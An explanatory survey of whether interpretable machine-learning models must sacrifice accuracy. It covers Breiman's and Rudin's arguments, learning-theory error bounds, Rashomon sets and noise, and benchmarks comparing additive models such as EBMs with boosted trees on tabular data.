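# Model Performance and Transparency: Whether They Trade Off, and Whether Explanation Improves Performance

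## The claimed trade-off and the terms it uses

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the idea that the machine-learning models which predict best are also the ones people find hardest to understand. A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, which a computer has fitted to examples. Some are short enough to fit on an index card, while others consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. If the idea is right, a hospital or court that insists on understanding its model must accept more mistakes. Some researchers deny this, and some hold nearly the opposite view, that people who can see why a model fails have a better chance of improving it.

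In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was inviting bids for a new programme on explainable AI, and the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed prospective bidders a chart of the claimed trade-off. The chart, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums, are at the accurate and unexplainable end. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, are at the other. Random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) and various statistical models are in between, so the families form a line sloping down to the right.

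Nobody measured those positions. Gunning marked the explainability axis "notional". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, called the whole figure a notional graph in 2019, and Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides, kept the label. The axes have no units and the points do not come from a data set, so the chart illustrates a belief rather than a result. DARPA did not treat the line as fixed. It wanted to fund techniques that would be more explainable at the same level of performance, and it used the chart to show bidders the gap it hoped they would close.

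### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's denial

The belief is older than the chart. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001), a statistician who did pioneering work on both decision trees and random forests, called it the "Occam dilemma", after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better.

In the late 1970s, Breiman studied delays in criminal courts and used Colorado's records to grow a large decision tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing. He explained it to the state's assembled judges, including a branch that separated off a "District N", where cases took longer. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and takes the majority vote. He gave forests an A+ for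 prediction and an F for interpretability, because tracing how 100 trees arrived at a vote is nearly impossible.

Unlike the chart, these grades were based on measurements. Breiman compared a single tree with a forest on ten data sets, counting errors on cases he kept out of training, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. The gap varied widely. On handwritten digits, the single tree got 17.1% wrong and the forest 6.2%. On breast cancer records the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%, and on diabetes records 25.3% and 24.2%. He concluded that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods", and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

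The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both the conclusion and the advice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent something recognisable, such as age or number of past offences. On such data, she wrote, simple methods often do about as well as neural networks and forests once an analyst has prepared the table properly. She also criticised the DARPA chart because its axes have no specific meaning and it is unclear which algorithms would reproduce it. Comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, she argued, would be unfair to interpretable models.

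Rudin's main example is predicting recidivism, meaning whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Courts in the United States use a commercial tool for this, COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicts arrest equally well. But COMPAS is only one model, and its workings are a trade secret, so matching it does not show that no complicated model could do better. Her stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones score about the same on this task, under many definitions of recidivism. She bases her broader claim partly on experience. After projects in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes decision that required a black box. She granted that deep learning had brought major gains for images, but thought designers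 could build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

Rudin later re-examined Breiman's own evidence in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). The trees in his comparison all came from one algorithm, CART, which, she points out, chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never searches for the best small tree overall. Breiman's B therefore applies only to CART, and a better tree may have existed that CART could not find. Computers can now find accurate small trees within minutes, which was impossible in 1984. Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. A linear model has to make risk rise or fall steadily with age, whereas a generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per input, so risk can drop with age and then level off. A person can still read each curve off a plot. She also argues on theoretical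 grounds that when a data set admits many almost equally good models (the Rashomon set), some of them are likely to be simple.

The falling line is still used as teaching material. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), contains its own version of the figure, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the interpretable, less accurate end. The accompanying text says that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. A caption adds that the figure assumes complex problems, and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. That exception is large because it covers much of what Rudin was discussing.

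### A loan decision, made two ways

Much of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms, which an invented example helps define. A bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. One analyst uses the bank's past loans to make a scorecard that adds 30 points for five years without a missed payment and 20 for a steady job, and subtracts 25 if debts exceed half a year's income. The bank lends to applicants who score 40 or above. A colleague trains a neural network on the same loans. It takes in two hundred facts about the applicant and returns a probability of repayment.

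Performance means how well a model does its task, by a stated measure on stated data. The bank could measure the share of past loans, kept out of training, whose outcomes the model predicted correctly. If the network gets 84% right and the scorecard 83%, the scorecard is one percentage point less accurate on those loans. The same comparison could turn out differently on loans made after a recession, because habits that predicted repayment in good years may stop doing so. A model that is more accurate than another on familiar data can therefore be less accurate on changed data.

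The scorecard is an interpretable model because its designer built its computation so that a person can follow it. An applicant with a clean record, a steady job and high debts scores 25, and the loan officer can see that the bank will refuse the loan and that the score would have been 50 without the debts. The term also covers models in which a person can follow only a specified part of the computation. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how the variables work together to models with a single light constraint, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as debts rise. She adds that no single definition suits every field.

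The network is an opaque model, or black box, because no one can follow its computation directly. Rudin also uses "black box" for models that a company keeps secret. Secrecy causes other problems, but publishing the formula would not change the model's predictions. Transparency can therefore reduce accuracy only when the model is too complicated to follow and making it transparent means building a different one.

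Another remedy is to keep the network and explain it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces. The bank could fit a short rule that reproduces most of the network's decisions on thousands of past applicants, and the rule might attribute a refusal to high debts. This explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, but it might not match. If the network relied on postcodes, and people in certain postcodes tend to owe more, a rule about debts would agree with most of the network's decisions even though the network did not use debts to make them.

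Rudin describes a real dispute of this form. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce that pattern without using race as an input. The simple model captured a trend in the scores but did not show how COMPAS calculates them.

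Rudin goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. That is true of an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but not of a narrower statement, such as that the network would have approved this applicant had her debts been £2,000 lower, which the bank can check by running the network again. Narrower explanations can still be incomplete. An attribution map, for example, scores each pixel of an image by how much it influenced the output, but does not show how the network used those pixels. Rudin shows one image whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

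Post-hoc explanation doesn't change the network's accuracy, because the weights stay the same and each applicant gets the same answer. (Mumuni and Mumuni warn that some methods tailored to one type of model interfere with it and make it predict worse, but a method that alters the model is no longer only explaining it.) A bank that chooses post-hoc explanation therefore keeps its model's accuracy but risks unfaithful explanations. The question of whether transparency reduces accuracy applies instead to models built to be interpretable, because their designers give up some freedom in what the model may compute. For example, a concept bottleneck forces a network to pass its prediction through a layer of human-named concepts. Mumuni and Mumuni expect methods of this sort to be more faithful, but warn that the added constraints may harm accuracy.

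### Necessary, common, or merely the case so far

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that went with Gunning's slides, combines two claims in one sentence. It asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, then observes that the existing methods that perform best are often the least explainable. The observation could be true even if the tension is not inherent. At least three different claims are called the trade-off, and they need different evidence.

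A trade-off is necessary if, on every task, any model people can follow must predict worse than the best one they cannot. One sound counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and Rudin offers the recidivism rules as one. Mumuni and Mumuni do not hold the claim either, since they make an exception for simpler problems. No number of counterexamples can refute the weaker claim that worse prediction is unavoidable on *some* tasks, and Rudin's 2018 paper allows for that possibility.

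Breiman's "generally" makes his dilemma a claim about how common the trade-off is in practice, and the answer depends on which tasks are counted. Transparent models might lose hardly any accuracy on hospital and bank records but a lot on photographs, so two surveys could reach different results and both be correct. Breiman's own ten data sets show some of this variation.

Another claim, a historical one, is that the best model built so far is opaque. The two sides agree on this for images and language, and Rudin wrote in 2025 that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields. This is weak evidence that the best model has to be opaque, because researchers have not put equal effort into interpretable models. Rudin complained in 2018 that universities were training researchers in deep learning and not in interpretable methods, and that belief in the trade-off had led many to give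 up trying. Someone choosing a model this year still faces the gap, whatever its cause, because they can choose only from models that exist.

### Whether explanation can raise performance

Those three claims all concern what a model loses by being transparent. A separate question is whether explanation can improve a model. Rudin thinks it can, because people who understand a model's results can correct the data behind it. In slides for DARPA, Turek makes a similar claim for Guided Zoom, a technique that compares the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and revises the decision where they disagree. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These modest gains came from adding an explanation method as a step in the computation, and did not require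 any human understanding. They support the view that explanations contain usable information, but they are not evidence about whether engineers who read explanations build better models.

An explanation may also help the user without changing the model. Turek summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants in all, and reports that explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. These studies measure the performance of a person and a model together, rather than the model's own performance.

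Different kinds of evidence can settle different questions. A mathematical argument can refute the claim that the trade-off is necessary, or identify conditions under which transparency must reduce performance, but it cannot show how often those conditions occur. Estimating that requires benchmarks, in which researchers train many models on the same data sets. The results hold only for similar data, and only if the researchers tuned the interpretable and opaque models with equal care. When a team builds an interpretable image classifier or language model and compares it with an opaque one, the performance gap reflects that particular design, and a better design might reduce it. Researchers can also test whether the reasoning that some language models write out before answering stays readable and faithful as accuracy improves.

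Case reports of gains from explanation can show that engineers used an explanation to find a fault and then fixed it, but they seldom show whether the engineers would have found the fault anyway. Teams also have little reason to publish explanations that didn't help. Experiments that give explanations to only some participants do show whether explanations help people find faults, though usually the experimenters planted those faults themselves. The most direct measurement comes from training a model on explanations and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained without them. Even then, a gain may come from the extra human labelling that the explanations required, unless the experimenters put the same labour into ordinary examples for the comparison model.

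## What learning theory says about requiring interpretability

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a model fitted to a limited number of examples will predict new ones. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) used it to work out what a designer gives up by requiring interpretability. Because researchers disagree about what interpretability means, they assumed that every model the designer could use had already been marked as interpretable or not, and left the term undefined. Requiring interpretability then means choosing only from the models marked interpretable.

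The models marked as interpretable could be decision trees below a certain depth, or image classifiers whose highlighted regions a panel of people considers sensible. The judgement can depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training examples. It must be yes or no, and it applies to whole models, not to explanations of single predictions.

### Two kinds of error

Call the full collection of models the large class and the marked models the small class. A learning algorithm looks at the training examples and picks, from whichever class the designer allows, the model that makes the fewest mistakes on them. That model's true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and it has two parts:

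true error of the chosen model = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest true error of any model in the class, so it doesn't depend on the training examples. If the real boundary between good and bad borrowers is curved, a class of straight lines has some approximation error no matter how many loans the bank has on file. Estimation error is the difference in true error between the chosen model and the best one in its class. It arises because the algorithm chooses a model using only a sample, and a mediocre model can do well on a sample by luck.

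The small class can never have a lower approximation error than the large class, because the large class also contains the small class's best model. The claimed trade-off is therefore partly right. With unlimited data and computing power, requiring interpretability cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it.

A smaller class may have lower estimation error. Let G be the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in a class, and call the model with the lowest true error the best model. The algorithm chooses the model with the fewest training mistakes, so the chosen model's training error is no higher than the best model's. The chosen model's true error is at most its training error plus G, and the best model's training error is at most its true error plus G. The chosen model's true error is therefore at most 2G higher than the best model's. Removing models from the class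 can lower G but never raise it, because G is a maximum over the class. The restriction may therefore raise the approximation error while lowering the upper bound on the estimation error, so the total error may rise or fall.

### A worked example

For a class of N models and m training examples, a standard result puts a number on G. With 95% probability, the estimation error is at most

2 × √((ln N + ln(2/0.05)) / (2m))

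where ln is the natural logarithm. Every extra model is another chance for a misleadingly good training score, but large flukes are so rare that only the logarithm of N matters.

Suppose the bank's large class contains 2^1000 models, the number that a thousand yes-or-no design choices would produce, and its small class contains 2^20 scorecards, about a million. Suppose also that the best scorecard is wrong five percentage points more often than the best model in the large class, an approximation gap of 0.05. The table shows the maximum amount by which the chosen model's error can exceed that of the best model in the large class.

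| Training examples | Choosing from the large class | Choosing from the small class |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.118 | 0.050 + 0.019 = 0.069 |
| 10 million | 0.012 | 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052 |

With 100,000 loans, the small class has the better guarantee despite the gap of 0.05. With 10 million, the larger class has the better guarantee, because the estimation error is almost zero while the gap is still 0.05. The two guarantees are equal at roughly 395,000 loans.

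These are worst-case guarantees rather than measured errors, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that the model an algorithm actually picks may do much better. The large class could well be more accurate with 100,000 loans. An enormous class can also have little room to overfit the particular kind of data at hand. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that "almost any type of tradeoff" is possible. With plentiful data, requiring interpretability lowers accuracy if the approximation gap is large and barely changes it if the gap is small. With a moderate amount of data, the requirement may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it by preventing overfitting.

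Any such improvement comes from using a smaller class, though, not from being able to understand the models in it. The derivation works for every restriction the designer chooses before seeing the training examples, including a restriction to a million unreadable networks. A designer who doesn't care about interpretability can choose a small class too, so requiring interpretability helps only if the designer would otherwise have used a class too large for the amount of data.

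### Why many good models might include a simple one

How much requiring interpretability reduces accuracy in the long run depends on the approximation gap, and nothing so far indicates how large that gap is. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, looked for reasons to expect a small gap. They started from Breiman's observation that many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data set. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

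Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the effect with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and boosted trees (a series of trees, each correcting the ones before) were about equally accurate on these records but relied on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled an external estimate of risk, the loss rose by 18% for the boosted trees and 2% for the logistic regression. When they scrambled a measure of how heavily borrowers were using their revolving credit, it rose by 3% for the boosted trees and 23% for the logistic regression.

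The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest training error in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in this set. In a class of 100,000 models where the lowest training error is 20%, a margin of one percentage point includes every model with a training error of 21% or less. If 1,000 models meet that threshold, the ratio is 1%. For classes with infinitely many models, Semenova, Rudin and Parr measure volume instead of counting models. They also define a true Rashomon set, which uses true error in place of training error.

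If the true Rashomon set of the large class contains at least one model from the small class, a designer who searches only the small class can get close to the best accuracy in the large one. The penalty for limited data then depends only on the size of the small class. To see how likely this is, Semenova and colleagues treat the small class as a random draw from the large one. If 1% of 100,000 models are in the true Rashomon set, the chance that 526 random draws all miss it is about 0.5%. If only 0.1% are, it takes 5,156 draws to make the chance of missing it that small. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody picks interpretable models at random, and that a designer can't check whether the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because true errors are unknown.

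Their more realistic argument uses geometry. Picture each model as a point in space, with two models close together if they make similar predictions.

1. Assume that a small change in a model's predictions makes only a small change in its error.
2. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ.
3. Pack as many balls of radius δ into the Rashomon set as will fit without overlapping. The centre of each ball is a good model, so by the second assumption each ball contains a simple one.
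4. Since the balls do not overlap, these simple models are all different. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

The simple models also come from a small class, so their training errors are a fairly reliable guide to their true errors.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every good model has a simple neighbour, and neighbours have similar errors, then the best model has a simple neighbour of similar accuracy, whatever the size of the Rashomon set. A large set helps when simple models are thinly spread, because it can contain a ball wide enough to include one.

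Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, partly because shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones, but it can fail. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines when a decision tree built from simple tests can imitate a fixed target rule. Suppose the rule is whether a point lies inside a circle. A tree that tests only a point's horizontal position cannot imitate this rule, however deep the tree is. A tree that can test which side of any straight line a point is on can imitate it as closely as desired, but needs more and more lines as the data crowd towards the circle's edge. If there is an empty band around the circle, a polygon drawn inside the band separates the points perfectly, and the number of sides it needs depends only on the band's width.

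Bressan and colleagues proved that, for decision trees that ask simple kinds of question, there are only three possible cases. Either trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the target, or they can but there is no general limit on their depth, or one fixed depth is enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy. Even a tree of fixed depth may be hard to read. For example, a tree that reproduces a regular polygon with fifty sides must contain at least fifty different questions, although it can classify any single point with about seven.

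Semenova, Rudin and Parr also looked for the pattern in 38 public data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of five percentage points. Where the ratio was relatively large, five standard learning methods, some simple and some complicated, had training results within about five points of one another. They suggest that if several quick methods perform about equally well on a data set, its Rashomon set is probably large, and the harder search for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

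However, even the "large" ratios were only about 10^-37 of one percent. At that ratio, the small class in the random-draw argument would need around 2^132 models for us to be confident that it contains a good one, far more than the few hundred in the illustration. A class of that size would still have a lower estimation error than the bank's large class of 2^1000 models, because estimation error depends on the logarithm of the class size. The evidence for the geometric argument is also indirect. We would expect large ratios to correlate with tied methods if the argument's assumptions were roughly true, but the researchers say the correlation does not prove them.

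### From noisy outcomes to many good models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that large Rashomon ratios are common in fields such as lending and criminal justice because outcomes in those fields are noisy, meaning partly random. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay because one of them loses her job.

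Noise makes a model's measured error less stable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and noise flips each recorded outcome with probability 20%. The model's predictions then differ from the recorded outcomes in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). An error that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The researchers prove that random flipping raises the variance in general, and extend the result to cases where some groups have noisier outcomes than others.

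Higher variance allows a wider gap between training error and true error. In large samples, the dominant term in the bound on this gap is proportional to the standard deviation, which rises by 46% in the example.

An analyst who tests the model on held-out data sees the gap and switches to a simpler class of models. An experiment simulated this by adding noise to four data sets and using held-out performance to choose the depth of a CART tree. The best tree became shallower as more noise was added.

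Finally, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of possible decision trees, and the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The researchers prove this for full decision trees, assuming that the good trees sort their cases clearly and that some inputs are of little use. They also found larger ratios in simpler classes when they ran calculations on 19 data sets, using trees and linear models. Good models are therefore relatively common in the analyst's new class, and the geometric argument suggests that some of them are even simpler.

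That last step raises the ratio by shrinking the class, so it doesn't show that noise adds any good models. In a separate experiment that does address this, the researchers kept the class fixed at small trees of depth four and flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set went up.

Arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%. After 20% of the labels are flipped, their measured errors are 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the margin is four points, the worse model now falls within the Rashomon set.

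The worse model has not become any better at its task. Whether that matters depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from real randomness, such as an applicant losing a job, no model can use the lost information, and three points is the true difference between the two models. If it comes from clerical errors, the worse model still misjudges five more applicants per hundred, but the bad records hide the difference. The researchers expect real data to contain both kinds of noise, and cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy.

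The gap between training error and true error shrinks as the number of examples grows, so an analyst with ten million records has less reason to simplify than one with ten thousand. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. They prove it directly for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, but that proof covers noise in the inputs, not the outcomes.

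### Problems with little noise

In her 2025 paper, Rudin draws the strong conclusion from this work that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" Breiman's Occam dilemma, provided there is enough noise and the simple class can approximate the complicated one well.

Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems, in which the same input can lead to different outcomes, from noise-free ones, in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Her example of a noisy problem is predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s, where complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. She considers computer vision and language noise-free, and says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Her claim about the Occam dilemma therefore covers much of what hospitals, courts and banks do with tables of data, but not the fields in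 which opaque models have been most successful.

The bounds of Dziugaite and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. When the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the limit on estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. If the best of the bank's 2^1000 models never makes a mistake, the standard bound for that case guarantees an error of at most about 0.007 with 100,000 examples, compared with 0.118 before. The guarantee for the small class, whose best model is still wrong 5% of the time, stays at 0.069. So without noise, 100,000 examples are enough to give the large class the better guarantee.

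Rudin and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels with no noise. A black box's outputs are labels of this kind, which is why, they explain, imitating an existing black box generally does involve a trade-off. A bank may thus find that a scorecard fitted to real loans is as accurate as its network, but that one fitted to the network's decisions reproduces them poorly.

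Noise is only part of the explanation. Rudin and colleagues note that the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set have little noise, yet almost any method does well on them because the classes are so far apart. The next word of a text, by contrast, is noisy by Rudin's definition, since the same opening can continue in many ways, but large neural networks still dominate language tasks. Her other condition seems to fail there, because nobody has found a simple class of models that comes close to the complicated one.

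### Simple models that are hard to read or hard to find

In the random-draw argument, Semenova and colleagues call a model simpler if it comes from a class with fewer members. This statistical definition doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. For example, a thousand neural networks with randomly chosen weights form a much smaller class than all the decision trees of depth three on fifty inputs, but only the trees are readable. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. To get from the theorems to her conclusion, one has to assume further that the small class consists of readable models and that they still approximate the complicated ones. This is plausible for shallow trees on many tabular datasets.

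Even when a readable and accurate model exists, finding it may take too long to be practical. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Suppose a bank's rule approves an applicant who has a clean record and a steady job, or has low debts and owns a home, or has a guarantor. This rule is an OR of three lists of conditions, which a loan officer could learn in a minute. Now suppose the bank has lost the rule and wants to recover it from past decisions, using n yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Earlier researchers had proved that no algorithm can reliably learn such rules and write them in this form in time that grows polynomially with n. The proof assumes that two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

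The task becomes manageable if the answer may take another form. The original rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold, each made of one condition from each of the original lists, such as "a clean record or low debts or a guarantor." An algorithm can write out every possible requirement and cross out any that an approved applicant failed to meet. With 200 facts there are 64 million to check, which a computer can do. The result can predict as well as the original rule, but it may contain too many overlapping requirements for a loan officer to use. The limit on the number of examples needed is also higher, growing with n³ instead of n. In this case, requiring the readable form leaves the approximation error unchanged but makes the computation impractical.

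The difficulty extends to the models Rudin recommends. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best small decision tree, rule list or scorecard with whole-number points can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Such results describe the worst case, so they do not conflict with the fast tree searches Rudin reports.

An algorithm that takes shortcuts also introduces optimization error, which Dziugaite and colleagues define as the difference between the training error the algorithm reaches and the lowest training error possible in the class. CART appears to do this regularly, since Rudin and colleagues report that it rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers rerun it many times on different subsets of the data. When a CART tree is less accurate than a forest, part of the gap may therefore be optimization error.

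## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how much accuracy the best interpretable model loses on a particular kind of data, because theory doesn't settle the question. Tabular data suits these comparisons well because interpretable and opaque methods can work from the same columns.

### How researchers run a comparison

For each data set, researchers set some records aside as a test set. They train every model on the rest, trying different settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree or the size of a network. They keep the settings that work best on records the model did not train on, and then score each tuned model on the test set. The difference in score between the best opaque model and the best interpretable one is the performance lost by requiring an interpretable model. To summarise results across data sets, researchers usually average the models'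 scores or ranks.

The way a comparison is set up can favour one model over another. A model tuned over hundreds of settings has an advantage over one run with its defaults, whichever is easier to interpret. The choice of data also matters. For *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) took data from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of 450 data sets, but left out the synthetic ones, many of which come from exact physics equations and would favour methods that are good at recovering formulas. Billa and colleagues also warn that researchers often run comparisons to introduce their own model, which can unintentionally bias the results towards it.

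Researchers also have no agreed measure of interpretability, so they have to decide which models count as interpretable. Billa and colleagues included k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, because a person can look those cases up. They limited decision trees to a depth of six, since deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A researcher who allowed a depth of twenty might report a smaller performance gap between interpretable models and others, but only by classing unreadable trees as interpretable.

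### How an additive model makes a prediction

Many of the interpretable models that do well on tables are generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per input. Suppose a bank fits a GAM to three facts about each loan applicant. To score an applicant, a loan officer finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each curve, reads off the height, and adds the three heights to a fixed baseline.

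| Term | Applicant's value | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 1.0 |
| Years since last missed payment | 5 | +0.8 |
| Debts as a share of yearly income | 60% | −0.9 |
| Years in current job | 3 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 1.2 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−total) turns the total into a probability of repayment, here 77%. Debts of 60% lower the total by 0.9 whatever the applicant's job or payment record, so the officer can explain each term separately.

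An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees. The curves start flat. The algorithm fits a tiny tree to the current errors using only one feature, such as debts, and adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Ordinary boosted trees also correct their errors gradually, but each tree can mix several features, so the trees don't add up to one curve per feature. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) compared ways of learning GAM curves and found that a method based on collections of trees consistently beat earlier ones.

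An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. If high debts are a worse sign in people who are new to their jobs, the model can learn a grid of debts against years in the job. If the grid subtracts a further 0.4 for this applicant, the total drops to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. A person can still read the grid, but the contribution of debts is no longer a single number. The model would make the same prediction if it subtracted 1.1 through the curve for debts and 0.2 through the grid, instead of 0.9 and 0.4. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) treats this as a limit on interpretability, because a feature's own contribution can change when the modeller adds interactions.

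*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives examples in which different GAM algorithms led to different insights. A GAM's curve shows exactly what that model computes, which let researchers spot a dangerous pattern in a model of pneumonia deaths. But a different GAM trained on the same patients' data might have produced a different curve.

### Very small models on 90 data sets

A study published in 2022 compared comprehensible and opaque models on all 90 of the Penn collection's data sets with two possible outcomes. It counted a decision tree, a set of rules or a logistic regression as comprehensible only if it had at most seven elements (nodes, rules or coefficients), because seven is a common estimate of how many items people can hold in mind. The opaque models were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines (which draw curved boundaries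 between classes), and trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements.

The best opaque model beat the best small model on 62 of the 90 data sets. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct with the share of actual positives it found. The gap was small on most data sets and very large on a few, while on a few others the small models did much better. A bank could therefore learn little about its own loans from the average gap, since its data might belong to any of these groups.

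Two features of the design affect how to interpret the 62 wins. For each data set, the team picked the best model on each side by its test score. The opaque side had up to six candidates and the small side three, which gave the opaque side more chances of a lucky score. The team also left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest opaque models on tabular data, and GAMs. The result concerns how much performance is lost when a model is limited to seven elements, a much tighter limit than most definitions of interpretability require.

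The team then found that the gap was larger where a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was noise or irrelevant to the outcome. Both kinds of model performed worse on noisier data, but the opaque ones declined more. This fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noisy problems tend to have good simple models, although a regression on 90 data sets cannot establish the cause.

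The team also trained small models on the predictions of the best opaque model instead of the recorded outcomes. These surrogates were slightly more accurate, on average, than small models trained directly, but still less accurate than the opaque model. The improvement came from the data sets where the opaque model had outperformed the small ones. The team suggests that the opaque model filters out noise and anomalies before the small model is trained. But the surrogates could also take two forms that the directly trained models could not, so some of the gain may come from the wider choice of methods.

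### Additive models against boosted trees and networks

Results look better for interpretable models when comparisons include GAMs. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets. They searched widely for good model settings and used cross-validation, which repeats training and testing on different splits of the data, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. An earlier comparison, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, found modern GAMs competitive with six common models on twelve data sets.

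"No strict trade-off" means that the more readable model doesn't always predict worse, but a lender can't learn the size of the gap from it. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average gaps in AUC on 40 data sets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used programs for boosted trees. RuleFit is a linear model whose inputs include rules, and the two IAIML models are compact models introduced in the paper.

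| Model | Mean AUC | Mean rank among the six |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 3.85 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 4.55 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 3.85 |

The EBM and LightGBM are practically level. The researchers had no obvious reason to favor the EBM, since it beat both of their own models. The EBM had a clearer lead on 16 synthetic data sets, with an AUC of 0.9350 against 0.9301 for the better of the two boosted-tree programs, which illustrates how much the choice of data matters. Compactness did lower performance, with the compact models trailing the top three by roughly 0.006 to 0.014 in AUC.

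Such results also depend on whether the EBM can use pairs of features. The inventors of IGANN, a GAM that learns its curves with neural networks, reported that it could outperform EBMs, especially on small data sets. Billa and colleagues often found the EBM stronger, and attribute the disagreement to the inventors' use of EBMs without pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another additive model, also uses an EBM without pairs as its baseline. That is reasonable for comparing purely additive models, but testing how well EBMs can perform requires allowing pairs.

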